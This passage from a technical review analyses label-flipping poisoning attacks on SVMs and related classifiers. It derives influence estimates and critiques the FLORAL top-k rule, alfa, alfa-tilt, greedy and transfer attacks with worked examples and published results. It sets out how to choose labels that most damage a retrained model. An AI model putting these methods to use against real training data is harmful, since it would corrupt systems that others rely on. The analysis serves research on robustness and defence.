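The first term is the frozen-coefficient effect. (A flip changes the label by −2yℓ, and multiplying by that gives the earlier formula.) The other two terms correct for retraining. Differentiating the two conditions gives the equations for the unknown rates:

yₛ f′(xₛ) = 0 for every margin vector s other than ℓ

yℓ f′(xℓ) = −f(xℓ) if ℓ is itself a margin vector

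Σⱼ∈S yⱼ α′ⱼ = −αℓ.

With m margin vectors, these are m + 1 linear equations in m + 1 unknowns. Their matrix is the same for every ℓ, so one factorisation covers all n labels. The system sometimes has no unique solution, for example when the SVM has no margin vectors.

For a reserve vector, αℓ is zero and ℓ is not in S, so the right-hand sides are all zero and so is every rate. Like the frozen coefficients, the derivative therefore captures no influence from reserve vectors.

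For margin vectors, it also gets the direction of a label flip's effect wrong. The second equation gives f′(xℓ) = −1, because f(xℓ) = yℓ on the margin. Lowering a label from +1 to 0.8 therefore raises the score at that point, although a flip to −1 should lower it. The hinge loss depends on the label times the score, so a point with a label of 0.8 needs a score of 1.25 to reach the margin.

In the example, solving the equations for the point at 1 gives rates of −0.5 for both w and b. The flip changes the label by −2, so the estimate is w = 2 and b = 1, which puts the boundary at −0.5. Retraining on the flipped label puts it at 2, on the other side of the original boundary. Retraining with labels between 1 and −1 moves the boundary left at first, to about −0.22 when the label is 0.64. At that label the point's coefficient reaches C, and the boundary then moves back to the right. It reaches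 1 by the time the label is 0.25 and is still there at a label of 0, which has the same effect as deleting the point. It ends at 2 when the label is −1.

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues state that the groups will change as the labels change. Their gradient attack, alfa-cr, therefore updates the SVM after every small step instead of extrapolating to a full label flip.

### Influence functions

Influence functions avoid in-between labels. They shift a little of the point's weight in the training objective from the true label to the false one. Halfway through, the training set contains half a copy of the point with each label. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* gives the resulting estimate for a full flip, where θ stands for the model's parameters and L for the loss:

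change in θ ≈ −(1/n) H⁻¹ [∇L(x, −y) − ∇L(x, y)].

The gradients ∇L show how the loss at this point changes with the parameters under each label. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, including any penalty. It measures how strongly the rest of the data constrains the parameters in each direction.

In logistic regression the bracket simplifies to exactly y·x, however well or badly the model fits the point. The estimate is then

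−(1/n) H⁻¹ y x,

which has the same form as the exact result for least squares in the previous section.

Inverting H directly takes a lot of computation for large models. Koh and Liang instead solve one linear system per test point, then compute one inner product for each training point. For logistic regression on text and loan data, Yang and colleagues' method took 19 to 300 milliseconds per test point to estimate the effect of relabelling each training point and pick a set to flip.

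SVMs are harder, because the hinge loss consists of two straight pieces with a corner between them. Its second derivative is zero on both pieces and does not exist at the corner, so H contains only the penalty on w. Suppose someone flips the label at 3 in the example, with the bias fixed at 0. The formula then gives a change in w of −3, when the true change is −2/3. Koh and Liang saw the same kind of overestimate when they deleted points from a linear SVM that separated handwritten 1s from 7s. They fixed it by rounding off the corner. With s = y·f(x), their smoothed loss is

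t · log(1 + exp((1 − s)/t)),

which approaches the hinge loss as t goes to zero. With t = 0.001, the estimates for the 100 most influential training points had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of retraining, and with t = 0.1 the correlation was still 0.91. These tests covered deletions only. Koh and Liang point out that the formula also applies to changes of label, but they did not test attacks of that kind.

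On the four points, smoothing replaces an overestimate with a severe underestimate:

| Method | Flip at 1 | Flip at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | w = 1, b = −2 | w = 0, b = −1 |
| Frozen coefficients | w = 0, b = 0 | w = 1, b = 0 |
| Label derivative | w = 2, b = 1 | w = 1, b = 0 |
| Influence function, smoothed with t = 0.001 | w = 0.997, b = −0.003 | w = 0.994, b = −0.002 |

The smoothed loss curves very sharply at the two margin vectors, so the formula holds them almost fixed. This is accurate at the start of the flip, while their coefficients can still rise to balance the new one, but wrong once either coefficient reaches its upper limit.

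Estimates near zero can also be correct. In the twelve-point version, which has three copies of each point, flipping a single copy does not move the boundary. But adding the estimates together can mislead an attacker. When all three copies at 3 are flipped, the sum of the smoothed estimates predicts a w of about 0.99, while retraining gives w = 0.

### Estimates for groups of labels

Influence functions estimate a group's influence by summing the estimates for its members. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* stresses that this additivity is a property of the approximation, not of retraining. The formula treats the parameters as linear in the weights on the training points, and the quantity of interest as linear in the parameters, so it omits interactions between training points.

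Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) ran the most thorough test, which concerns removing training points, in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. They trained logistic regression on five datasets and built 1,700 groups for each, containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training points. They chose groups whose effects should be hard to estimate, such as clusters of similar points. The estimates were often far off in size, and usually too small, but they ranked the groups well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. An attacker who only has to choose between groups could use that ranking, although Koh and colleagues also construct examples in which the estimates rank groups poorly.

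Comparing influence functions with a Newton step, which recomputes the Hessian without the removed points, separates the error into two parts. The Newton step was much closer to the results of retraining, so most of the error came from using a Hessian that still included the removed points. For logistic regression, this part is zero when the attacker flips labels, because the second derivative of the logistic loss is the same for both labels. A flip therefore leaves the Hessian at the original parameters unchanged, and the two estimates coincide. The remaining error comes from the curvature changing as the parameters move.

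The remaining error can still matter. To find a small set of labels that reverses a prediction, Yang and colleagues add up the individual estimates, largest first, and stop as soon as the estimated probability crosses the decision threshold. (*How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (Yang, Jain and Wallace, 2023) uses influence functions in a similar way for deletions.) This leaves almost no safety margin, so a slight overestimate can mean that the set fails to reverse the prediction. This probably explains some of the failures after retraining. On the loan data, the search itself found a set for only 61% of test points.

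Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) show in *Groups Don't Move as One* that a group's summed influence can hide members whose opposite effects cancel. In their experiments, the estimates tended to be worse for groups whose members differed more, and a correction based on those differences improved the estimates.

Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, avoid the approximation altogether for least squares. Removing a set of points G changes the coefficients by exactly

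−(XᵣᵀXᵣ + λI)⁻¹ X_Gᵀ r_G,

where Xᵣ holds the features of the points that remain, X_G those of the removed points, r_G their labels minus their predictions, and λ is an optional penalty. The right-hand part is a plain sum over the removed points. The inverse depends on the whole set, which is why the effects of removals do not add up. Label flips leave the inverse unchanged, so their effects do add up.

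### Where the estimate is exact

The same holds for kernel ridge regression, which fits the labels +1 and −1 by squared error with a penalty λ and can draw curved boundaries. Its score at a test point x is

f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ yᵢ, with c = (K + λI)⁻¹ k,

where K is the table of kernel values among the training points and k lists the kernel values between x and each of them. The weights c contain no labels. Flipping label i therefore changes the score by exactly −2cᵢyᵢ, and the effects of several flips add up. The main cost is the table K, which has n² entries. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar and colleagues found it too demanding for full image datasets. When they trained a single kernel regression model on all the data, they used only a smaller set of 1s and 7s.

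SVM dual coefficients normally depend on the labels, but Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that they don't when C is small enough. For an SVM without a bias term, if the absolute kernel values in each row of K sum to at most 1/C, then every dual coefficient equals C, whatever the labels.

The proof is short. Without a bias, the dual problem is to minimise

½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ yᵢ yⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) − Σᵢ αᵢ

subject only to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C. The derivative with respect to αᵢ is

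yᵢ Σⱼ αⱼ yⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) − 1.

No αⱼ exceeds C and every label is +1 or −1, so the sum is at most C times the row sum of absolute kernel values. That product is at most 1 by assumption, so the derivative is never positive. Raising any coefficient therefore never increases the objective, and the minimum is reached when all coefficients equal C.

When every training point's score lies between −1 and 1, no point is beyond the margin under either label, and the SVM becomes a vote weighted by similarity. The frozen-coefficient formula, the crudest of the estimates, is then exact.

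The condition holds only when C is small. With 100 training points whose kernel values are all close to 1, C must be no more than about 0.01, and with 50,000 such points no more than about 0.00002. For an RBF kernel, each point's similarity to itself is 1, so every row sum exceeds 1 and C must be below 1. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues used cross-validation to choose C for RBF-kernel SVMs on five real datasets and got values from 1 to 64, so the theorem covers none of those SVMs. Mohgaonkar and colleagues accept that such a small C may not give the best accuracy on clean data, but report that accuracy remains competitive.

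The condition is also necessary for the result to hold for all labels. If some row sum is above 1/C, some choice of labels makes every term in that row's sum positive. With all the coefficients at C, the derivative for that row is then positive, so lowering that row's coefficient improves the objective. But an attacker with a small budget may not be able to change enough labels to produce this case.

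The theorem does not hold with a bias term, which requires the two classes' coefficients to have equal sums. If 50 of 100 points have each label, all the coefficients can equal C. Flipping one label leaves 49 points in one class and 51 in the other, so at least one coefficient in the larger class must fall below C.

### The fewest flips that reverse one prediction

With fixed weights, finding the best flips for one test point is easy. Take each training point's kernel value with the test point, multiply it by the point's label, and reverse all the signs if the original score was negative. These are the points' contributions a₁, …, aₙ, and their sum A is positive. Flipping a label changes the sign of its contribution, so flipping a set F turns the sum into

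A − 2 Σᵢ∈F aᵢ.

The sum becomes negative once the flipped contributions add up to more than A/2. Greedy selection takes the largest contributions first and stops at that point.

Greedy selection uses the fewest possible flips. If it stops after k flips, the k − 1 largest contributions add up to at most A/2, so no set of k − 1 flips can reverse the prediction. This is also a guarantee for the defender, and certificates of robustness build on it. Sorting the contributions is the slowest step, so the method is practical for very large training sets.

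Two predictions with the same score can take different numbers of label flips to reverse, depending on how the contributions are spread across the training points. Suppose five points contribute 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, −0.3 and −0.2, which sum to 1.5. The largest contribution is more than half the sum, so flipping that one label reverses the prediction and brings the sum to −0.3. Now suppose ten points contribute 0.15 each. The sum is again 1.5, but five flips only bring it to zero, which still counts as a positive prediction. The attacker needs a sixth flip, which brings the sum to −0.3.

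With a narrow kernel, a few nearby training points tend to contribute most of a prediction. When Koh and Liang trained an RBF SVM to tell photographs of dogs from those of fish, training images far from the test image in pixel values had almost no influence on its prediction. With such a kernel, an attacker may need only a few flips to reverse one prediction, but each flip affects few other predictions.

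The greedy argument extends to more than two classes. Mohgaonkar and colleagues train one SVM per class and predict the class with the highest score. They state that finding the fewest flips that produce one particular wrong class is NP-hard. Finding the fewest that produce any wrong class is still easy, because the attacker only has to make some other class score higher than the one originally predicted. If a third class scores higher than both, the prediction has still changed.

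The argument does not extend to overall accuracy, where the same flips must reverse predictions at many test points. Suppose three labels contribute 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 to one prediction and 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5 to another. Each set of contributions sums to 1.5, so the flipped contributions must total more than 0.75 to reverse a prediction. If an attacker with two flips chooses the labels that contribute most to the first prediction, they flip the first and third. This reverses the first prediction but not the second, for which the flipped contributions total only 0.6. Flipping the first and second labels reverses both predictions.

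## Choosing points by their dual coefficients

Sorting the contributions to one prediction gives the best flips for that prediction. An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy needs a ranking that does not depend on a single test point. Ranking points by their dual coefficients takes the least extra computation, because SVM training already produces them. Bal and colleagues use this ranking in the attack that forms one half of their defence, FLORAL, which trains an SVM against an attacker who keeps flipping labels. An attacker could also use the attack alone.

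### The randomized top-k rule

The attack works as follows:

1. Train a kernel SVM and read off the dual coefficient α of each training point.
2. Rank the points by α and keep the B highest as the candidate pool.
3. Choose L of the B candidates at random and flip their labels.

(The paper writes k for L, which explains the name, and λ for α. It calls B the attacker's budget, although only L labels change.)

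Behind the rule is an optimisation problem, the inner problem of FLORAL. Let uᵢ be 1 if the attacker flips label i and 0 otherwise. The attacker's problem is then:

maximise over u: Σᵢ αᵢ uᵢ

subject to: y′ᵢ = yᵢ(1 − 2uᵢ) for every i, and exactly L labels change.

The objective is the sum of the flipped points' coefficients, so the attacker can maximise it by sorting the points once and flipping the L with the largest coefficients. In the bilevel problem from the first section, the attacker maximised the error of the retrained classifier. This objective includes neither the error nor the retraining, so the attack's effectiveness depends on how well α predicts damage.

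The attacker needs to know the coefficients, so this is a white-box attack. Bal and colleagues suggest that an attacker without access could fit their own kernel SVM to whatever data they have and rank points by its coefficients.

They give two reasons for the random draw, which are that it accounts for the attacker's budget and that it reduces the risk of settling in a local optimum. The first is hard to follow, since an attacker with L flips could flip the top L points. The second makes more sense inside a training loop, where a model trained on the same flips every round might adapt to those and stay vulnerable to others.

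Randomness does dilute the attack. Each candidate has the same chance of a flip, L/B. The L highest-ranked points are all in the pool, so the expected number of flips among them is

L × L/B = L²/B.

When B = 2L, on average L/2 of the flips land on the L highest-ranked points and the other L/2 on the next L. For L = 25 and B = 50, the expected number of flips among the top 25 points is 12.5, with a standard deviation of about 1.8. The chance of drawing exactly the top 25 is about 1 in 126 trillion.

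Bal and colleagues use B = 2L in their experiments, but their algorithm requires L to be far smaller than B, which would spread the flips more thinly. With B = 10L, only a tenth of the flips would land on the top L points.

The pool can also get so large that it is hardly limited to the most influential points. On Moon, a synthetic dataset of two interlocking half-moons with 500 training points, the largest setting is L = 125 and B = 250, so the pool is half the training set. On 20,000 film reviews from IMDB, the largest setting is L = 6,250 and B = 12,500, so the pool is more than 60% of the reviews.

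In FLORAL, the attacker gets a new budget every round. The model takes one gradient step on the flipped labels, then the attacker receives the new coefficients and starts again from the original labels. Only L labels are wrong at a time, but the attacker can flip many more over a run. If the pool of 2L points never changed, each candidate would have the wrong label in about half the rounds, and after ten rounds fewer than one candidate in 1,000 would never have been flipped. A 5% budget in FLORAL is therefore different from a 5% flip budget on a fixed training set, where the attacker chooses once.

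With more than two classes, Bal and colleagues train one SVM per class and pool the highest-ranked points from each. The attacker then picks L points from the pool at random and draws their new labels from a preset distribution.

### The argument for high coefficients

In their conference slides, Bal and colleagues equate poisoning the labels of influential points with identifying the top L support vectors. They argue in the paper that support vectors define the decision boundary and that the ones with the highest coefficients matter most to it, so flipping their labels does the most damage.

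The first premise holds for the classifier the attacker starts with, but flipping a label creates a new training problem that can have different support vectors, as happened with the point at 3 in the four-point example. Bal and colleagues seem to allow for this in a caption, where they write that label poisoning can affect both near-boundary and distant points, whereas attacks on features work best near the boundary.

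There is a better case for the second premise than the paper makes. At the solution, each training point pulls on w with weight α in the direction of its label. Suppose the attacker flips the label and the classifier has not yet moved. The point now violates the margin, so it pulls with the full weight C in the opposite direction. The total change in pull is

(C + α) × the length of the point's feature vector.

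This change is C times the point's length for a reserve vector and 2C times the length for most error vectors. If the clean model misclassified the point badly, with y·f(x) below −1, the old pull disappears and no new one replaces it, so the change is only C times the length. A higher coefficient therefore usually means a stronger initial push. With an RBF kernel, which Bal and colleagues use throughout, every point has length 1 in the kernel's feature space, so only the coefficient matters.

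But the coefficient can change the push by a factor of two at most. With a linear kernel, differences in length can easily outweigh that. In the four-point example, the push is 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 for the point at 1 and 1 × 3 = 3 for the point at 3. Retraining only starts with this push, and the final effect depends on how far the other points can offset it.

The third premise is the weakest because it assumes that α determines how much effect relabelling a point has. In the four-point example, a pool of B = 2 consists of the points at −1 and 1. With L = 1, the rule flips one of the two less damaging labels. With L = 2, it flips both, their effects cancel, and the error is zero. With B = 4 and L = 2, the pool contains all four points, so the rule becomes random flipping, and the average error over the six possible pairs is 50%. An example this small exaggerates the problem, but it shows that the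 sum of coefficients can be largest when the damage is smallest.

### Ties at the top

In a fully trained soft-margin SVM, only margin vectors can have coefficients strictly between 0 and C. A linear SVM with d features has d + 1 adjustable numbers, and each margin vector imposes one equation on them, so there are normally at most d + 1 margin vectors. With two features, normally at most three points have coefficients strictly between 0 and C, and all the others tie at 0 or at C.

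RBF SVMs can have many more margin vectors, but their error vectors still tie at C. If 40 points tie at C and B = 10, the pool contains ten of them, and which ten depends on how the sorting routine breaks ties, perhaps by position in the file. When C is small enough for the theorem of Mohgaonkar and colleagues to apply, every coefficient equals C and the ranking contains no information. If the classes are easy to separate and C is large, there may be fewer support vectors than places in the pool, and reserve vectors fill the rest in arbitrary order.

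Bal and colleagues assume in their convergence proof that these ties don't occur. The proof requires the attacker's problem to have a unique solution at equilibrium, so there must be a gap between the L-th and (L+1)-th largest coefficients. If more than L points have α = C, there is no gap. The proof also requires that the attacker choose the same labels whenever the coefficients are close enough to their equilibrium values. Taking the top L meets this condition, but drawing at random from a larger pool does not. The theorem therefore covers the rule with B = L, while the experiments use B = 2L.

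Oddly, ties at C probably never arose in the main Moon experiments, because training stopped too early. FLORAL starts with all coefficients at zero. With an RBF kernel and step sizes this small, one gradient step can lengthen the vector of coefficients by at most the step size times √n. On Moon the step size was at most 0.0007, with 500 points and 500 rounds, which gives a maximum length of

500 × 0.0007 × √500 ≈ 7.8.

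No single coefficient can exceed this, and C was 10 or 100.

A different tie can arise at the beginning, however, because FLORAL runs one warm-up round before the attacks start. If that round is an ordinary gradient step from zero, it gives every point in a class the same coefficient, with slightly higher values in the smaller class. The first attack would then draw its candidates from the smaller class in no meaningful order, as long as that class had at least B points.

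Later steps give the points different coefficients. While the labels stay fixed, each step changes a coefficient by the step size times 1 − y·f(x), keeping it between 0 and C. The coefficient of a point with y·f(x) = −1 therefore grows four times as fast as that of a point with y·f(x) = 0.5. After some rounds, the top-ranked points tend to be those the model has fitted worst.

### Flips that agree with the model

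A fully trained SVM gives every misclassified point the maximum dual coefficient, C, so these points tie for the top of the ranking. A partly trained SVM is likely to rank the most badly misclassified points first. Either ranking is awkward for an attacker, because flipping a misclassified point's label makes it agree with the model.

These flips can still do some harm, since each one removes a correct label that was helping to place the boundary correctly. But the model's predictions near the point already tend to match the new label, so the flip can overturn few correct predictions. If the point was an outlier deep inside the other class, the flip may even improve accuracy on other data.

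Training points that the model already misclassifies can use up the whole budget. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert fitted a linear SVM to 100 training points whose classes have a parabolic boundary. Before any flips, it misclassified 23.5% of the test points. If its error on the training points was similar, about 23 of them had the maximum coefficient simply because they were misclassified. An attacker who ranked points by α could have used all 20 flips on them.

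The same behaviour is useful to a defender when the training labels are already poisoned, because the points that the model misclassifies are often the poisoned ones, and flipping their labels corrects them. Bal and colleagues say that FLORAL implicitly sanitises corrupted labels, and this is probably part of how it does so.

An attacker could avoid the problem by skipping every point with y·f(x) below zero. The remaining points at α = C would then all be correctly classified points inside the margin, close to the boundary. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert tested something similar, a nearest-first attack that flips the points closest to the boundary. Any point strictly inside the margin has α = C, so nearest-first is roughly a high-coefficient attack that breaks ties by distance. They compared it with flipping the furthest points first, with 20 flips in each case:

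| Data and kernel | No flips | Random | Nearest first | Furthest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight boundary, linear | 1.8% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 9.5% |
| Straight boundary, RBF | 3.2% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 26.5% |
| Parabolic boundary, linear | 23.5% | 28.8% | 29.2% | 40.5% |
| Parabolic boundary, RBF | 5.1% | 9.4% | 10.1% | 12.9% |

Flipping the furthest points did more damage in all four cases. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert call nearest-first the least effective strategy and attribute this to the tolerance of soft-margin SVMs, but it did better than random flips in three of the four cases, slightly in two and clearly in one. With 100 training points, the small differences mean little, but the gap between 3.5% and 26.5% is hard to dismiss. The comparison is indirect, though, because nearest-first can include reserve vectors when fewer than 20 points lie inside the margin.

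### The case against distant targets

Bal and colleagues considered maximising the hinge loss instead but rejected it. They argue that such an attacker would choose the points farthest from the boundary, and that these attacks are easy to distinguish. They cite the 2012 paper for this, but Xiao, Xiao and Eckert use similar words there to describe a malicious labeller who deliberately mislabels examples that are easy to tell apart. Xiao and colleagues did not test whether a defender could detect the flips.

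The claim is still plausible, but it changes the attacker's goal from doing the most damage to doing the most damage without being caught, and the inner problem has no penalty for detection. If stealth were the only aim, the best targets would be the points the model already misclassifies, where a flip usually does little damage.

Bal and colleagues also object that the hinge loss is only a stand-in for accuracy. It is an upper bound on the number of errors, so an attacker can raise it without causing more errors. For example, eight test points with a loss of 1.2 each are eight errors, but their total loss is smaller than that of a single misclassified point with a loss of 10. This criticism of attacks based on the hinge loss is fair, and it applies at least as strongly to the sum of dual coefficients, which does not bound the number of errors.

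Their most convincing argument is about speed. Even approximate attacks that account for retraining are slow to repeat every round. At three seconds a run on 300 points, the 2012 attack would take about 25 minutes over 500 rounds, and far longer on a dataset the size of IMDB. Sorting 500 coefficients takes a tiny fraction of a second. For adversarial training, a crude attacker who responds to the model every round may well be more useful than a strong one who is too slow to run. This justifies using the rule inside FLORAL, but it is not evidence that flipping the labels with the highest coefficients does the most damage.

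### Which experiments test the rule

FLORAL applies the rule during training, but most of the poisoned datasets in the main experiments came from other attacks. Bal and colleagues poisoned the Moon dataset by training a linear classifier on clean data and flipping the labels of the points farthest from its boundary. They dismiss similar attacks as easy to spot, but with 25% of the labels flipped, this one cut an ordinary SVM's accuracy from about 97% to 72%.

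For IMDB, they fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on clean reviews and flipped the labels of the examples with the largest gradients of the loss with respect to the input. In logistic regression, this gradient is largest for the examples that the model gets most wrong, so ranking by gradient may have the same weakness as ranking by high coefficients. The experiments on the two datasets do not test the top-k rule as an attack on a fixed training set.

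The test of that kind is in an appendix and uses 13,007 images of handwritten 1s and 7s from the MNIST dataset. Bal and colleagues report that they used the randomized top-k attack with 5%, 10% and 25% of the labels poisoned, but they do not give the pool size or the number of rounds for this dataset. They also ran alfa-tilt, one of the attacks by Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, on the same data. With 10% of the labels flipped, the top-k rule did more damage, leaving an ordinary SVM with 92.0% accuracy, compared with 97.0% under alfa-tilt. With 25% flipped, alfa-tilt did slightly more damage. High-coefficient points can therefore be good targets on some data, even though the argument for choosing them is weak.

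## Choosing labels by their effect after retraining

The top-k rule ranks labels once, using the clean SVM, without accounting for what happens when the defender retrains on the flipped labels. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues describe four attacks that consider retraining when choosing which labels to flip: alfa, alfa-cr, alfa-tilt and correlated clusters. All four are heuristics, so the best possible flips could do more damage than any of them. They differ mainly in how much retraining they do and in what they measure afterwards.

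### Alfa

Alfa (adversarial label flip attack) is the 2012 method of Xiao, Xiao and Eckert in revised notation. It searches for a set of labels that the clean classifier fits badly but the retrained classifier fits well, so training on them must move the decision boundary a long way.

For each training point, let ξ⁰ be the clean SVM's hinge loss with the true label and ξ¹ its loss with the false one. Let ε⁰ and ε¹ be the same two losses for the new classifier. A variable q between 0 and 1 gives the share of the point's weight that goes to the false label. Alfa tries to minimise

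½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ [(1 − qᵢ)(εᵢ⁰ − ξᵢ⁰) + qᵢ(εᵢ¹ − ξᵢ¹)]

over both the classifier and the q's, which may add up to at most L. Doing both at once is hard, so the attack alternates:

1. Hold the classifier fixed and choose the q's. The objective is linear in q, so this is a linear program.
2. Hold the q's fixed and choose the classifier. This is a quadratic program, namely SVM training with every point entered twice, once with each label, at weights 1 − q and q.
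3. Repeat until nothing changes, then flip the L labels with the largest q.

When every flip costs the same, the linear program is just a sort. It sets q = 1 for the L points with the highest score

(ξᵢ¹ − ξᵢ⁰) − (εᵢ¹ − εᵢ⁰),

as long as those scores are positive, and q = 0 for the rest. The quadratic program is then ordinary SVM training on the flipped labels.

On the first pass there is no retrained classifier yet, so the algorithm sets every ε to zero, leaving only ξ¹ − ξ⁰. With m = y·f(x), this difference is 1 + m for m > 1, 2m for −1 ≤ m ≤ 1, and m − 1 for m < −1. It always increases with m, so the first pass picks the L points that the clean SVM classifies correctly with the widest margin.

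Later passes correct this choice. A point keeps a high score only if the retrained classifier fits its false label better than its true one. Isolated, distant points move down the ranking if the new SVM does not fit their flipped labels, and points in regions that it now assigns to the other class move up.

On the four-point example with L = 2, the outer points start with a score of 4 each and the inner points with 2. Alfa flips the outer pair, and retraining swaps the two classes, so every test point is misclassified. The scores are now 6 for the outer points and 2.67 for the inner ones, so alfa selects the same pair again and stops. The inner pair has the highest dual coefficients, but flipping it causes no error.

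Neither step can raise the objective, and Xiao, Xiao and Eckert report that alfa usually converges within 5 to 10 rounds. But it can converge on a poor set of flips, because it always starts from the most distant points. The objective is also slightly odd for an attacker, because it counts the new classifier's loss on unflipped training points against the attack instead of rewarding errors that spread to them.

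### Alfa-cr

Alfa-cr (short for continuous relaxation) lets labels take in-between values and follows the label gradient derived earlier in the discussion of influence estimates. It uses the objective from the original attack problem, which is the retrained SVM's hinge loss on the true labels plus the penalty on w.

Each iteration moves the labels a small step in the direction that raises the objective, clips any label that leaves the permitted range, and updates the SVM. The update can start from the previous coefficients, so it doesn't need a full training run. At regular intervals, the attack converts the best soft labels found so far into hard flips by flipping the labels that have moved farthest from their true values. It flips one label the first time, two the second, and so on up to L.

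The gradient is zero for reserve vectors, so the first step can only change the labels of support vectors. Later steps can change the labels of other points once a later version of the SVM gives them weight. Of the four attacks, alfa-cr therefore starts out closest to targeting support vectors, and on the four points this leads to a worse choice of label. With L = 1 and small steps, the two inner labels shrink toward zero, because this lengthens w and so raises the penalty term. At a size of about 0.71, their coefficients reach C and the objective starts to fall. The attack gets stuck there and flips one of the inner labels, which gives an error of 25%, whereas flipping an outer label would have given 50%.

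### Alfa-tilt

Alfa-tilt is a revised version of the attack that Biggio, Nelson and Laskov proposed in 2011. Both versions generate many candidate sets of flips and keep the best. The older one kept the set with the highest test error, while alfa-tilt looks for the set that rotates the boundary most. It works like this:

1. Train the clean SVM. Give each point a score s, equal to y·f(x) divided by the largest such value in the training set.
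2. Draw a random SVM by picking its coefficients and bias at random, and compute a second score q for each point in the same way.
3. Compute v = α/C − 0.1·s − 0.1·q for every point and flip the L labels with the lowest v.
4. Retrain and measure the angle between the old w and the new one.
5. Repeat from step 2 with a new random SVM, and keep the best set.

The first term dominates v. A reserve vector with s = 0.8 and q = 0.5 has v = −0.13, while an error vector with s = 0.1 and q = 0.5 has v = 0.94. If there are enough reserve vectors, nearly all the flipped labels belong to them. This nearly reverses the top-k rule and applies the earlier argument that flipped reserve vectors draw the boundary toward them.

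The random SVM makes the flips push the real boundary to rotate in a single direction. Points with a high q are on the correct side of the random boundary, so after the flip their labels all contradict it. Positive points on one side become negative, and negative points on the other side become positive. Without the random SVM, the effects of flips on opposite sides could easily cancel.

The angle is a proxy for error. If the data spread evenly in all directions around a centre, two boundaries that cross there at 45° disagree on a quarter of the points. But the angle does not reflect damage from a shift of the boundary. In the four-point example, flipping the label at 1 moves the boundary from 0 to 2 without rotating w.

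The attack is meant to rotate the boundary as much as possible, but the printed formula and the pseudocode both maximise the cosine of the angle, which is largest when there is no rotation. Implemented literally, they would keep the candidate set that tilts the boundary least. A correct implementation minimises the cosine.

### Correlated clusters

The fourth attack searches by trial and error. It starts from a small population of randomly chosen single flips. For each member, it tries out random changes to one label at a time, either adding a flip or undoing one, and retrains the SVM to count the errors on the original training labels. It then repeats four steps:

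1. Take the most damaging change found so far and apply it, which creates a new set of flips (a "cluster").
2. If the new set has more than L flips, undo the one whose removal serves the attack best.
3. Try out a random sample of further changes to the new set, retraining for each.
4. Drop the worst set from the population.

The attack returns the most damaging set of flips it tried. It is the only one of the four attacks that chooses flips by counting the retrained classifier's errors on true labels, and it can find flips that do little damage alone but a lot together.

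The method requires a lot of computation. Each label enters the random sample with probability L/n, so each new set takes about L retrainings on average. With 100 flips among 500 labels, a thousand rounds would take about 100,000 training runs, compared with perhaps ten for alfa.

### Greedy flips with full retraining

*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) proposed a simpler search. The attack flips each remaining label in turn, retrains the model, and measures the average loss on a separate validation set. It keeps the flip that raises this loss most, then repeats the search until the budget runs out.

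For 20 flips among 100 labels, this takes 1,810 retrainings. For 2,000 flips among 20,000, it would take 38 million. *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (2024) reduces the computation for label-flipping attacks on a different type of model, decision trees, by rebuilding only the part of the tree that a flip can change and first trying the labels that require the least rebuilding.

The greedy search never reverses a flip, so it can perform poorly when flips interact. In the twelve-point example, which has three copies of each of the four points, no single flip moves the boundary, so all candidates tie in the first round and the search chooses arbitrarily.

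The attacker must know the training data, features, learning algorithm and its loss, and needs validation data from the same source. Paudice and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic and defend it as a worst-case analysis. They tested the attack on a linear classifier with hinge loss, using 100 training points at a time. With 20% of the labels flipped, the average error was 2.8 times the error without flips on breast-cancer data, 6.0 times on handwritten 1s and 7s, and 4.5 times on spam. They did not compare the attack with random flips or test whether the same flips harm other models. They expected an aggressive attack to pick points far from the decision boundary, and based their defence on this expectation.

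### Attacking a model the attacker cannot see

All the attacks so far assume that the attacker knows the victim's learning algorithm. Zhao and colleagues dropped this assumption, though their attacker still needs the training data. They chose label flips against a substitute model and applied them to a different victim.

The attack by Zhao and colleagues can steer the victim toward any target classifier. To lower accuracy, the attacker reverses every training label, trains a classifier on the result, and uses its weight vector w* as the target. The attack then maximises the cosine of the angle between the victim's weight vector w and w*. For a linear SVM, reversing all the labels reverses the weight vector, so alfa-tilt's formula should have had this goal. Zhao and colleagues include the bias in the vector, so the cosine also depends on shifts of the boundary.

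The search resembles alfa-cr. Each label gets a value between 0 and 1 for how strongly the attack wants to flip it, with random starting values. Each step moves these values along a gradient, scales them back to the budget, flips the labels with the highest values and retrains. The gradient is cruder than alfa-cr's, since it leaves out any change in the dual coefficients:

change in w per unit change in label i ≈ αᵢ xᵢ.

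Only support vectors of the current poisoned SVM have a gradient above zero. The random start brings other points in, which may be why Zhao and colleagues keep the best of 50 runs.

The attack beat both alfa and random flips against linear SVMs. On the W8a dataset of 10,000 points, flipping 30% of the labels cut accuracy from 90% to 30%. This is accuracy on the training points, where a model that memorised the false labels would score 70%. The attack clearly did more damage than that, but test accuracy would have been a better measure. The attack also ran faster on large datasets than alfa, which solved two optimisation problems per round. Some of that gap is avoidable, since one of the two problems can be solved by sorting when every flip uses the same amount of the budget.

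To test transfer, Zhao and colleagues chose flips against one model and trained other models on the poisoned labels. These are the accuracies with 30% of the labels flipped:

| Dataset | Chosen for linear SVM, used on linear SVM | Chosen for linear SVM, used on RBF SVM | Chosen for RBF SVM, used on RBF SVM | Chosen for RBF SVM, used on linear SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 40% | 49% | 55% | 82% |
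| Spambase | 45% | 55% | 54% | 83% |
| Skin | 56% | 58% | 38% | 94% |

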